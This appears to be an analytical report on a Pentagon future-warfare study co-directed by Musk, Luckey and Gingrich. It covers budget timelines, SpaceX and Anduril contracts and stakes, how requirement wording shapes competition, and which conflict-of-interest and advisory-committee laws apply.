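Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, the day after Hegseth commissioned the study. If the co-directors publish the interceptor recommendation on 28 January 2027, fiscal 2028 will be about eight months away. The Pentagon has to settle its part of the budget request well before the fiscal year starts, so a report in late January would leave very little time for new ideas.

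| Route | Earliest money | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Money that Congress has already provided | February 2027 | Hegseth takes it from another program |
| Fiscal 2028 budget | 1 October 2027 | The Pentagon makes a late change to its request, or Congress adds the money itself |
| Fiscal 2028 budget, if Congress is as slow as this year | December 2027 or later | The same, followed by a wait under stopgap funding |
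| Fiscal 2029 budget | 1 October 2028 | The Pentagon includes the interceptor in its normal planning |

The delay in the third row is quite likely. When Congress hasn't agreed on a budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps money flowing roughly as before. This suits existing programs but is bad for new ones. *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026) reports that two weeks before fiscal 2027 began, the Space Force expected to hold that year's new programs until December.

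The December date may have been optimistic. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund. Congress had still not settled the matter by 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

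Even the size of the budget is uncertain. The watchdog groups put it at $1.5 trillion in their complaint, but Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, expects the final figure for fiscal 2027 to be closer to $1 trillion. He also says Congress has run out of time for reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. A smaller budget would make it harder to fund anything new, because established programs would already be competing for the money.

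If the interceptor gets funding on 1 October 2027 and Hegseth's one-year target holds, troops could have it in the autumn of 2028. If it takes the three to eight years he complains about, they would get it between 2030 and 2035. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so on all but the fastest schedule a different defense secretary will decide whether to keep paying for it, and may not care about Musk's views on air defense.

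Michael oversees the study, so he can learn its likely conclusions long before January and put them into the fiscal 2028 request. There is no public evidence that he is doing this, though it would be hard to see from outside. If he did, the study would affect the budget sooner than the table suggests, but the Pentagon would be asking Congress to fund recommendations that nobody outside had been able to read.

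### Shortcuts

The Pentagon can start some work without waiting for a new budget by reprogramming funds, which means moving money that Congress provided for one purpose to another. Liberty Nation quotes Hegseth's promise to give program leaders the authority "to move money and quickly adjust the priority of system performance". Moving money this way could get work on the interceptor started within weeks. But the money has to come from another program, and that program's contractor and the members of Congress whose districts build it may object, so reprogramming works better for tens of millions of dollars than for tens of billions.

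The Pentagon can also pay a company for rapid prototyping, in which it builds a few working models for troops to try before anyone commits to a large purchase. This is probably the best approach for an uncertain idea, because a failure costs little. But a dozen good interceptors can't defend many air bases. The Pentagon still needs a proper budget to buy thousands, and getting one can take a long time, even after a prototype succeeds.

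Congress can also act on its own. The Senate committee recommended almost $92 billion more than the administration's regular request for fiscal 2027, for munitions, defenses against drones and other purposes. It also complained about the "lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". A senator who likes the interceptor could add money for it in 2027 even if the Pentagon's request didn't include it.

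The same committee's bill shows how far new weapons get by these means. It would provide $1.9 billion to buy munitions from what it calls new entrants, such as low-cost cruise missiles and Blackbeard, an Army missile program that would also get $118 million for further development. The $1.9 billion is substantial, and Congress found it without help from Musk or Luckey. But the bill would also provide about twenty times as much, $40.6 billion, for multiyear contracts to make more of nine established munitions.

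These shortcuts work best for things that already exist. A company with a finished drone can sell it next year, while a laser that nobody has built has to go through every step. So the recommendations most likely to change what the military buys soon are the ones that resemble existing products, and Anduril's business is developing products before the government orders them. The conflict of interest would remain even if the study had very little effect on American weapons in general, because it could still help the co-directors' companies.

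### Advice the Pentagon already had

The study may also change little because the Pentagon already has plenty of ideas about future war. The Joint Staff and the services do their own research, and earlier defense secretaries took outside advice on technology from the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial technology that the military can use.

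Much of the study's subject is familiar to these people. Space near the Moon is probably the most exotic part of the assignment, but Defense One had already reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the Pentagon must prepare for battles there. Peniston's (2026) *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, the site's account of the Quantico speech, links to that story. Gingrich has been keen on the Moon for much longer. In his 2012 presidential campaign he promised a permanent American base there by the end of his second term, as Waldman (2026) recalls in *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, a hostile opinion piece. Waldman objects to these people studying future war, not to studying it as such.

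A new panel can still help by choosing among the old ideas, which is a more modest job than discovering the future of warfare but probably a more useful one. Offices may each have a favorite technology, and a report backed by the defense secretary could settle which ones get money first.

To do the study well, the co-directors would have to say what the Pentagon should stop buying. Officials can easily agree that drones are important, but funding shifts when someone decides that drones are more important than a particular ship or aircraft. Public accounts of Hegseth's memo don't include a request for programs to cut. According to Cancian's summary, Hegseth's plans for "legacy" systems are a separate initiative.

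The F-35 is an obvious test. Musk has called its design a mistake and crewed fighters obsolete. The Senate committee's bill includes $11.1 billion for buying, modifying and sustaining the jet, plus $2.9 billion for research and testing. If the public report recommends more drones without mentioning the F-35, the services can carry on as before. A recommendation to buy fewer F-35s will cause a serious fight and make it much easier to tell whether the study has any influence.

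Hegseth himself gave a reason to be wary of lists of future weapons when he said at Quantico that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. He is right, because an interceptor that beats today's drones may be useless in two years, and the Pentagon will need to change its order quickly. If the co-directors take that seriously, their advice on how to test and field weapons could stay useful longer than their advice on which ones to buy.

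### How quickly Hegseth can move

The best reply to these doubts is that the usual pace depends on a defense secretary who accepts it, and Hegseth doesn't. He told the audience at Quantico that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He acted on that belief in the summer of 2026, when he created by memo a drone office that reports directly to the top of the department, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. He gave it powers that had belonged to the services, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

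The department also says that its Drone Dominance program has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran, a figure that *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* repeats. The number shows that the Pentagon can buy simple machines quickly when it wants to, but not how well they worked.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in the same speech as the study, is an even better example. On 30 November Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are in charge of setting it up, issued a one-page memo with a schedule, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, 31 December to confer with Congress about new purchasing powers, and 7 January to send the president a nominee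 for commander. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

That line shows how Hegseth might carry out the study's recommendations too. If he wants the interceptor, he can give the project to an official he trusts, have them use existing powers and money, and dare Congress to object. A former commander of the old process might hate this approach, but no step in it takes eight years.

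But a new unified command needs authorization in law, Vincent notes, whatever powers the secretary delegates in the meantime. The command also needs start-up funds, which are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Coons has since said that Congress has no time left for one. Hegseth is good at moving authority around by memo, but he can't appropriate money that way, and his successor could reverse many of his changes by the same means.

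His orders don't always seem to reach the bottom of the organization either. Shortly before the Quantico speech, a US Army unit in Europe that specialized in drone warfare received orders to become a traditional infantry battalion again, the Associated Press reported. Lawmakers from both parties asked the Army to explain. The Army may have had a good reason, but the change is odd when its civilian leader is trying to build an entire command around drones.

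Hegseth is also changing who will receive the findings. He has ordered the services to cut the roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals by 20 percent by 1 January 2027, four weeks before the study is due. That may leave fewer senior officers willing to defend old programs, but it will also remove some of the experience needed to run new ones.

The command's schedule suggests that he isn't waiting for the study before he acts. He listed autonomy as one of the study's five fields in the memo that set it up, yet West and Strasiser plan to have a commander nominated three weeks before Musk, Luckey and Gingrich report. The effort to set up the command has named leaders, tasks with deadlines and the power to give the services instructions. The study has a deadline for its report but no public plan for what anyone must do afterward.

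## What SpaceX and Anduril could gain from the findings

The study's first recommendations to take effect will probably be for things companies can already deliver, so it matters what SpaceX and Anduril sell now. Forster (2026), in *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing*, reports that the watchdog groups credit SpaceX with roughly $8 billion in defense contracts and Anduril with around $25 billion. Although Anduril's total is about three times SpaceX's, Anduril probably isn't three times as big a defense contractor, because contract totals often mix money a company has received with money it may never receive.

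### Ceilings, obligations and payments

A contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to spend, and a payment is money the company has received. For example, the Army might sign a five-year contract for up to $100 million of drones, commit $20 million for the first batch, and pay $5 million when the first ten arrive. The company's press release will usually lead with the $100 million ceiling.

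On 5 October, five days after Hegseth commissioned the study, Anduril announced its newest large contract, an Army award worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The award expands Next Generation Command and Control, a system that lets units share data from sensors and other equipment. The base period is worth $162.8 million, or 9 percent of the maximum, and the Army may have reasons not to buy the rest. Army leaders called a desert test in July a success, but the hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

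Despite its timing, the October award can hardly have been a reward for Luckey's work on the study. The Army had already picked Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June, after the two companies spent nearly a year developing rival versions.

The Pentagon initially obligated $33 million of a possible $100 million in an earlier contract for a battlefield data network, according to Defense Daily. If Anduril's $25 billion had the same proportions as the October award, about $2.3 billion of it would be firm. Other contracts will differ, so this figure only illustrates how misleading a total can be when it consists mostly of ceilings.

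The stated value of a smaller purchase tends to be closer to what the military actually spends. The Army placed a $65 million order with Anduril for hardware and shelters for TITAN, a ground station that gathers data from satellites and other sensors, according to Singsit (2026) in *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware*. The Marine Corps spent nearly $16 million on Anduril's Pulsar-Lite, which protects armored vehicles from drones. The Marines cited an "urgent need" and made the purchase sole-source, meaning without competition, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Marine Corps awards Anduril nearly $16M for Pulsar-Lite EW system*.

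That purchase is tiny by Pentagon standards, but the co-directors' advice could benefit SpaceX and Anduril fastest through sole-source purchases. If the study convinced the Marines that they urgently needed something only Anduril makes, the company would not have to compete for the contract.

SpaceX's largest recent awards are for satellites. On 26 May the Space Force gave it a $2.29 billion agreement to build a network connecting military sensors and weapons around the world, as Reuters reported in *US Space Force awards SpaceX $2.29 billion contract* (2026). The price is fixed, so SpaceX must cover any cost overruns. Later the same week SpaceX won $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft and other airborne targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Space Force Awards SpaceX $4.16 Billion for Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Constellation* puts the total for the two awards at $6.45 billion.

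These awards probably account for most of the $8 billion in defense contracts that Obis says SpaceX has received in 2026. SpaceX may well have won that much work, but the Pentagon has almost certainly not paid it that much yet. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was about $18.7 billion, and one-fifth of it came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion from the whole government, including NASA.

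The Pentagon's share of SpaceX's business may also be shrinking. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by leases of computing capacity. That is more than the two May awards will bring in over their entire lives. SpaceX would like the military's money but could do without any single program, while Anduril, a weapons company, has much less other business to rely on.

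### What the co-directors own

Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. In June, just before the company first sold shares to the public, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4 percent, which lets him choose the whole board.

Musk's share of the votes overstates his share of the company's value, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each and ordinary Class A shares carry one. But it can be used to calculate the smallest share he could own. If there were 1,000 votes in all, Musk would have 811 from about 81 Class B shares and 13 from 13 Class A shares. The other 176 votes could belong to at most 176 shares, so he would hold at least 94 of 270 shares, or just over a third. Some of his shares may depend on targets he hasn't met. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays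 out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that he gets another billion shares if SpaceX puts a million people on Mars.

Before the listing, observers expected SpaceX to seek a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Gives SpaceX $4.2B for Satellites to Track Airborne Targets*. At that valuation, a third of the company would be worth nearly $600 billion.

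This makes the simplest explanation of Musk's motives less convincing. Suppose the study led to an extra $5 billion contract for SpaceX, and the company made a 10 percent profit on it. Musk's third of the profit would be about $170 million, or about 0.03 percent of the value of his stake. He would be unlikely to slant his advice for that amount, though a bigger prize might tempt him, such as a decision to move much of the military's sensing into orbit.

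SpaceX could also lose business because of Musk's role. The company's filing lists his outside commitments among its risks, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) concludes that his entanglements "from DOGE to Brazil" could threaten its government work. A future administration might resent a contractor whose chief executive had helped Hegseth decide what to buy.

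Luckey's stake in Anduril is less clear. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO call Musk and Luckey "leaders and stakeholders of major defense contractors", which establishes an interest but not its size. Investors valued Anduril, then a private company, at $30.5 billion in June 2025, but that was before it won the 2026 contracts, so the figure is a poor guide to its current value.

Luckey's financial interest is probably more concentrated than Musk's, though critics talk more about Musk. A $5 billion contract could greatly change Anduril while barely affecting SpaceX, and Anduril has few other customers if the Pentagon stops buying its products. Whether either man's holdings are a problem under the law depends partly on his legal status in the study.

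#### Tesla and Gingrich

Tesla, which Musk also runs, owns a stake in SpaceX, so its shareholders gain a little when SpaceX does. Tesla committed in January 2026 to invest in xAI, Musk's AI company, and its investment became a stake in SpaceX after SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February. Tesla and SpaceX also plan a chip factory with Intel, partly to supply Tesla's Optimus robots. Tesla might be interested if the study recommended humanoid robots for carrying ammunition, but it is mainly a carmaker, and this is an unlikely way for Musk to profit. In May, Semafor noted speculation that SpaceX might buy Tesla, which would merge the two companies' interests.

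According to Forster, the watchdog groups' lawsuit treats Gingrich as one of the members without a financial interest. The groups object to him on political grounds, saying he does little to balance the panel because he is a close ally of Trump, who appointed Gingrich's wife ambassador to Switzerland and Liechtenstein. But Gingrich has worked as a consultant, and a consultant's clients can matter as much as his shares. A list of those clients would be a better basis for judging his financial interest than the groups' assumption.

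### How their products match the study's subjects

*Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026), an NPR report, points out that both companies could benefit from recommendations about autonomous weapons. Their businesses also overlap with other subjects of the study. The table compares Hegseth's five fields, and the two unusual domains the department named, with what each company sells or is developing.

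| Subject | SpaceX | Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Grok models and computing capacity | Lattice, software that connects sensors and weapons |
| Autonomy | An entry in a drone-swarm contest | Drones that fly alongside crewed jets |
| Robotics | Chips planned for Tesla's robots | Uncrewed aircraft |
| Directed energy | No weapon | Jammers, but apparently no beam weapon of its own |
| Biotechnology | No product; a hope of making drugs in orbit | No known product |
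| Space out to the Moon | Rockets, satellites and plans for a Moon base | Software that could combine data from sensors |
| Underground | No known product | No known product |

AI is a strong match for both companies. SpaceX already sells AI products to federal agencies, according to *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026), and its prospectus calls its government relationships "a structural advantage" as governments buy more AI products. Anduril's Lattice underpins the Army's new command system. Anduril sensibly says no single firm should control the whole system, but every drone or sensor the Army connects to it makes Lattice harder to replace.

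Anduril is well ahead of SpaceX in autonomy. In June the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drone wingmen, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. Six other companies are competing to develop the software that flies them, so even a recommendation to buy more of these drones would spread the money among several companies. SpaceX's main step into this field is the drone-swarm contest that Bloomberg Government described in *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

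Neither company seems to have much to gain directly from biotechnology, directed energy or tunnel warfare. SpaceX has more than 23,000 lasers in orbit, but they carry data between satellites and can't shoot anything down. SpaceX mentions making pharmaceuticals in space only as a long-term aim in its filing. Anduril's jammers interfere with a drone's electronics or radio links, whereas a directed-energy weapon damages the drone itself. Two of Musk's other companies are closer to these fields, since Neuralink makes brain implants and the Boring Company digs tunnels. Neither is a major weapons supplier, but a full account of his interests should include them.

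The match is less suspicious than the table might make it look, because SpaceX now works in so many fields that almost any list of advanced technologies would include one of them. Hegseth also listed biotechnology and directed energy, which would be odd if he had written the list to suit these two companies.

#### Products that competitors need

A recommendation to spend more on missile defense could bring work to both companies. Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for the government, can track targets and give early warning of missiles, and Anduril makes interceptors. Both could also gain if other companies won the main contracts. Anduril might sell rocket motors to the company building the interceptors, and the company building the satellites might well hire SpaceX to launch them. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national-security launch program.

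A list of contracts that SpaceX and Anduril win after the study will miss part of what they gain from it. It could also overstate their gains, because many of those sales would have happened anyway. Correcting for this would require estimating what the Pentagon would have bought without the study, which nobody can do very precisely.

Anduril is also moving into more traditional equipment. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, reported on 6 October that the company planned a facility in Baltimore County, Maryland, with billions of dollars of investment, to help build attack submarines, crewed vessels of a kind the Navy has bought for decades. Anduril could therefore benefit if the study recommended more of them, even though most people would take that recommendation as a sign that the panel had resisted the appeal of new technology.

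### How the wording of a requirement changes who can bid

The following example is invented, and so are its technical details. Suppose the study recommends more sensors in cislunar space, so that the military can see what other countries' spacecraft are doing near the Moon. The Pentagon then has to turn that advice into a requirement. It could write:

> The system must find and track spacecraft longer than one meter between geosynchronous orbit and the Moon, and report their positions within six hours, starting in 2032.

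Geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometers up, roughly a tenth of the way to the Moon. Plenty of companies could bid for this job:

- Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which have built military satellites for decades.
- Blue Origin, Intuitive Machines and Firefly Aerospace, which build spacecraft for trips to the Moon.
- Advanced Space, a small Colorado company that has operated a NASA satellite in lunar orbit.
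- Companies that run telescopes on the ground and could sell their observations without launching anything, although the Moon's glare would make parts of the job difficult.
- SpaceX, which could adapt its existing satellites.
- Anduril, which could provide software to combine everyone's observations, probably as a partner.

The Pentagon could also write:

> The system must consist of at least 30 one-ton satellites operating near the Moon by the end of 2029. They must reach space in no more than two launches and exchange data by laser with the Space Data Network.

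Each condition has a reasonable justification. An enemy would find it harder to disable 30 satellites than three, fewer launches would save time, and the military is already paying for the network. But the conditions exclude the telescope companies and any small company that could build five excellent satellites but not 30. Each rocket would have to carry 15 tons most of the way to the Moon. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy could probably do that, but few other rockets now flying could. SpaceX is also building the backbone of the Space Data Network, so its engineers would know how to connect to the network before anyone else.

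Lockheed could still bid, but it would probably have to buy its launches and get the network's technical details from SpaceX, which would give SpaceX a large advantage before anyone submitted a price. A rule that the sensors must send their data straight into the Army's new command system could favor Anduril in the same way.

The first wording protects SpaceX's competitors more than it limits SpaceX's gains, because the winner might still hire SpaceX for the launches. Only the ground telescopes need no launches, which is a good reason to allow bids that use them, even if the telescopes turn out not to be good enough.

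The Pentagon could also split the work among several companies. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the Space Force has chosen companies besides SpaceX for its airborne-tracking satellites and expects to make more awards over the coming year. The Space Force is keeping those companies' names and contract values secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX has most of the program or only the largest known part.

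The co-directors can affect a requirement's wording without writing it themselves. If their report calls for "the ability to see what is happening near the Moon", officials can easily arrive at the first version. If it calls for "a large constellation near the Moon", it already contains much of the second. Musk's shares and SpaceX's contracts give him an interest in which phrase the report uses, but they don't show that his advice is biased.

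## Which ethics and disclosure rules apply to the co-directors

The Dispute Index notes that the Pentagon didn't tell NPR whether Musk and Luckey were special government employees or contractors. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which ethics rules apply to them. As of 5 December 2026, no appointment letter, financial disclosure, waiver or recusal (a promise to stay out of certain decisions) had become public for Musk, Luckey or Gingrich.

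The rules depend heavily on whether the co-directors are federal employees. If Musk is a temporary federal employee, he could commit a crime by recommending a program that would directly benefit SpaceX. If he is a volunteer on a panel that MITRE put together, the same recommendation might not break any federal ethics law.

The rules also depend on the group's status. If it is a federal advisory committee, it has to do much of its work in public. That requirement would apply in addition to the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which Musk has to obey if he is a federal employee.

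### If they are special government employees

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts without making them give up their other jobs. A typical example is a university cardiologist who spends a few days a year advising the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. The work can be unpaid. Musk held this status when he worked on DOGE.

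When an agency appoints a special government employee, it must expect them to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The study lasts 121 days, counting both the first and the last, so a co-director could work every day of it without exceeding the limit. Excluding weekends and federal holidays, it has 81 working days. Musk's time at DOGE doesn't count toward his limit, because he left in May 2025, more than a year before the study began. If he worked all 81 days, he would have 49 left to help Michael carry out the recommendations.

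People can also become federal employees through what they do, without the usual paperwork. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an informal adviser to the president didn't become an employee by giving him occasional advice, but did by coordinating the administration's work on an issue. Directing a Pentagon study sounds more like coordinating than like occasional advice, unless the people doing the work report to MITRE.

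#### What the criminal law forbids

The main rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, a section of the federal criminal code. It forbids an employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if he knows that he has a financial interest in it. The rule is broader than it may sound:

- Giving advice counts as taking part, so an employee can't escape the rule by pointing out that somebody else made the decision.
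- An employee has to treat the finances of his spouse, his minor children and any organization he works for as his own. Musk could sell every SpaceX share and still have a conflict as its chief executive.
- Prosecutors don't have to prove that the advice was bad or that he gave it in order to make money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if he broke the law willfully.

Gingrich's position is harder to assess. Section 208 doesn't automatically treat his consulting clients' interests as his own, but it does cover his fees and the interests of any firm that employs him. A separate impartiality rule could also require him to stay out of matters that directly involve a client.

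#### When broad advice becomes a particular matter

Section 208 covers only a "particular matter", and most of the legal argument about a special government employee on this study would be over whether the work counts as one. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the law for federal agencies, treats a matter as particular if it focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. A broad policy that affects a large and varied group does not qualify.

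In one of the office's examples, deciding how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, even though the decision will affect many businesses. The office does treat a decision about whether to close a certain oil pipeline in the war zone as a particular matter. The same meeting could cover both subjects, and an official with shares in the pipeline would have to leave the room when the discussion turned to closing it.

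Much of the study could pass this test. An employee who owns part of a drone company can probably help forecast how drones will change warfare, or argue that the military should invest more in autonomy, because thousands of companies and most of the armed forces have a stake in the answer. A recommendation to buy more of the Air Force's new drone wingmen is different, because the two companies with contracts to build them, Anduril and General Atomics, are clearly an identifiable class. Advice to build a constellation of satellites near the Moon falls somewhere in between, and much would depend on how specific the proposal was.

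Hegseth asked for recommendations on developing, testing and fielding new systems, so the panel is likely to address particular matters if it fully answers his request. These would most likely appear in the classified annex.

The law also requires the matter to have a "direct and predictable" effect on the employee's finances. A defense lawyer would point out that Hegseth has to accept the recommendation, Congress has to fund it and SpaceX has to win the contract before Musk gains anything. That argument would be strong for a general report and much weaker for advice about an existing program with one supplier. Prosecutors would struggle to build a case on the public report alone.

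Musk could stay within the law by recusing himself, but an adequate recusal might have to cover specific programs in launch, military satellites and AI. The panel would then lose his advice on rockets when it would be most useful.

#### Waivers

The Pentagon could instead give a co-director permission to take part despite his interest. There are two kinds of individual waiver, and either must be in writing before he acts.

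To grant the ordinary waiver, the official who appointed a co-director must find that his interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of his work. An official could justify that finding more easily for Musk than for Luckey, because any one contract matters less to SpaceX than to Anduril. But either waiver would look strange, because running a weapons supplier is close to the textbook example of a substantial interest.

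A more flexible waiver is available to special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees. To grant it, an official reviews the person's financial disclosure and certifies that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. That standard closely matches the argument for appointing founders, since Hegseth thinks their expertise is worth the trouble.

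But the Pentagon can use the flexible waiver only if the study is a federal advisory committee, and the lawsuit accuses the Pentagon of ignoring the rules for those committees. If the Pentagon denies that the study is an advisory committee, it gives up the waiver that best fits Musk and Luckey.

Members of such committees also get an automatic exemption for some conflicts of interest from their outside jobs, when the matter affects a whole class of employers in the same way. The exemption doesn't cover shares, so it would be of little use to a founder.

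Anyone can ask an agency for a copy of an individual waiver, although the agency may remove confidential details. Asking the Pentagon for any waivers given to Musk and Luckey would be an easy way to learn something about their status. If the Pentagon produced none, the result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that they aren't employees, they have recused themselves, or nobody did the paperwork.

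#### Disclosure and enforcement

A special government employee has to report his assets and outside jobs to the agency's ethics officials, usually on a confidential form. He files a public report only if he works more than 60 days in a calendar year in a sufficiently senior or well-paid position. There were only 63 federal working days between the start of the study and the end of 2026, so a co-director with a company to run is unlikely to work more than 60 of them. He doesn't have to state each asset's value on the confidential form, but an ethics official could still use it to identify private investments that outsiders don't know about.

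Employees also may not use nonpublic government information for private gain. That rule would bar Luckey from changing Anduril's product plans based on something he learned in a closed briefing. It would be hard to enforce against him, because he could say he had already planned the change.

Enforcement is weak more generally. The Justice Department enforces section 208, and watchdog groups can't sue under it. When Musk was at DOGE, the White House said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left much of the judgment to him. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on that period, lists dozens of actions as questionable. Warren is one of Musk's fiercest critics, but her staff conceded that not every action listed was illegal and wrote only that some "may have violated" the conflict-of-interest law. Musk kept his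 companies throughout his time at DOGE, which the law allows.

### If they are outside members of an advisory committee

An agency may also appoint people who aren't government employees to an advisory committee as representatives, who speak for an outside group such as farmers or airlines. Section 208 doesn't apply to representatives, because they are expected to favor the group they speak for. Luckey, for example, could represent newer weapons companies.

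That would be unusual at the Pentagon, which normally makes the outside experts on its standing advisory boards special government employees. It would also fit badly with Hegseth's description of the co-directors as people who would work out what America needs, since a representative's job is to speak for his industry.

The rules for the committee as a whole matter more when its members don't have to be impartial. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to a panel, task force or similar group that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Special government employees usually aren't either, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the act just by giving everyone on the panel that status.

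The act and the regulations under it impose several duties on the agency:

- It must explain why the committee is in the public interest, and file a charter before the committee meets or takes any action. The charter describes the committee's purpose, duration and cost.
- Members' points of view must be "fairly balanced" for the job they have to do, and the agency must guard against improper influence by special interests or by itself.
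- The agency normally has to announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, at least 15 days ahead.
- The public may attend meetings and submit statements, and a federal official must be present.
- Minutes, working papers, drafts and reports must be open to inspection, apart from material that is exempt under freedom-of-information law.

If the act applies, the Pentagon seems to have broken it on the first day, because the panel met the day Hegseth announced it, leaving no time for the required 15 days' notice. Project On Government Oversight and its fellow plaintiffs say the department has failed to meet "virtually every major requirement" of the law. The plaintiffs are not neutral, but the department could disprove much of their claim by producing a charter and copies of the notices.

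#### Secrecy and balance

The act lets an agency close all or part of a meeting to protect military secrets or companies' confidential information. The head of the agency has to give the reasons in writing, and the plaintiffs told the court that they had found no such document, Obis reports. The Defense Science Board has worked under the same law for decades and regularly discusses secrets, so it is difficult to argue that secrecy prevents a study of future weapons from following the act.

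The plaintiffs may have more trouble showing that the panel is unbalanced, despite the number of contractors on it. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a similar complaint about the Grace Commission, a group of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find ways to cut government costs. Anti-hunger campaigners objected that nobody on the commission represented people on food programs. The court accepted the commission's membership because the commission's job was to apply private business methods. Pentagon lawyers could similarly argue that a study of technology needs technologists.

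The comparison with the Grace Commission is limited, because its executives were there to find savings, whereas several members of this panel sell the kinds of equipment it might recommend. But judges dislike deciding which opinions a committee needs, and would find it much easier to rule on a missing charter.

#### Exceptions and likely defenses

Congress exempted committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve from the act, and let the Director of National Intelligence exempt others. The Pentagon has no general exemption. Committees that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration create follow separate, lighter rules. The act also doesn't apply when an agency consults people individually, even if it invites them all on the same afternoon. If Michael had called Musk about rockets and Luckey about drones, and then made up his own mind, he would not have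 needed a charter.

The government used a version of that argument in the 2025 lawsuits over DOGE. It said the plaintiffs hadn't shown there was a committee with fixed membership or group advice, and that the act gives private groups no right to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs dropped their case in March 2025 without a ruling on whether DOGE had broken the law.

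Those defenses look weaker here. The plaintiffs can point to 21 members, and Hegseth asked for a single set of findings and recommendations. He and Michael also run a federal agency, so CREW, Public Citizen and POGO can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency action. The Pentagon could still argue that the members give their opinions separately and that MITRE's staff turn those opinions into advice. Minutes of the two known meetings would help a judge decide whether that is true.

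The plaintiffs' motion of 16 November asks the judge to decide the merits and halt the work. Even if they win, the judge may prefer to order the Pentagon to release records, because the D.C. Circuit has called barring an agency from using a committee's report a remedy of last resort. The public would then learn more about the co-directors' role, but Hegseth could keep using their advice.

### If MITRE convened the group

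The Pentagon's best legal argument is probably that the panel belongs to MITRE. The Pentagon has said that a MITRE-run center manages the study, and agencies may pay contractors for advice without opening the contractors' meetings to the public. Under federal regulations, the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover a group that a contractor creates unless the executive branch actually manages or controls it.

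*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) is the leading Supreme Court case. For decades, the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the main lawyers' organization, to rate people the president might nominate as judges. Public Citizen, which is also suing over this study, argued that the department "utilized" the committee and so had to open the committee's meetings to the public.

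The Court disagreed, reasoning that if "utilized" simply meant "used", the act might apply whenever a president consulted his own party about cabinet appointments. It read the word to cover only groups tied closely enough to an agency that its officials could strictly manage them. The act didn't apply to the ABA's committee because the ABA had created it, chosen its members and paid its costs.

The study is much less independent than the ABA's committee, which already existed when the Justice Department began asking for its opinion. The Pentagon panel exists because Hegseth wanted a study, and he chose its three leaders and set its deadline.

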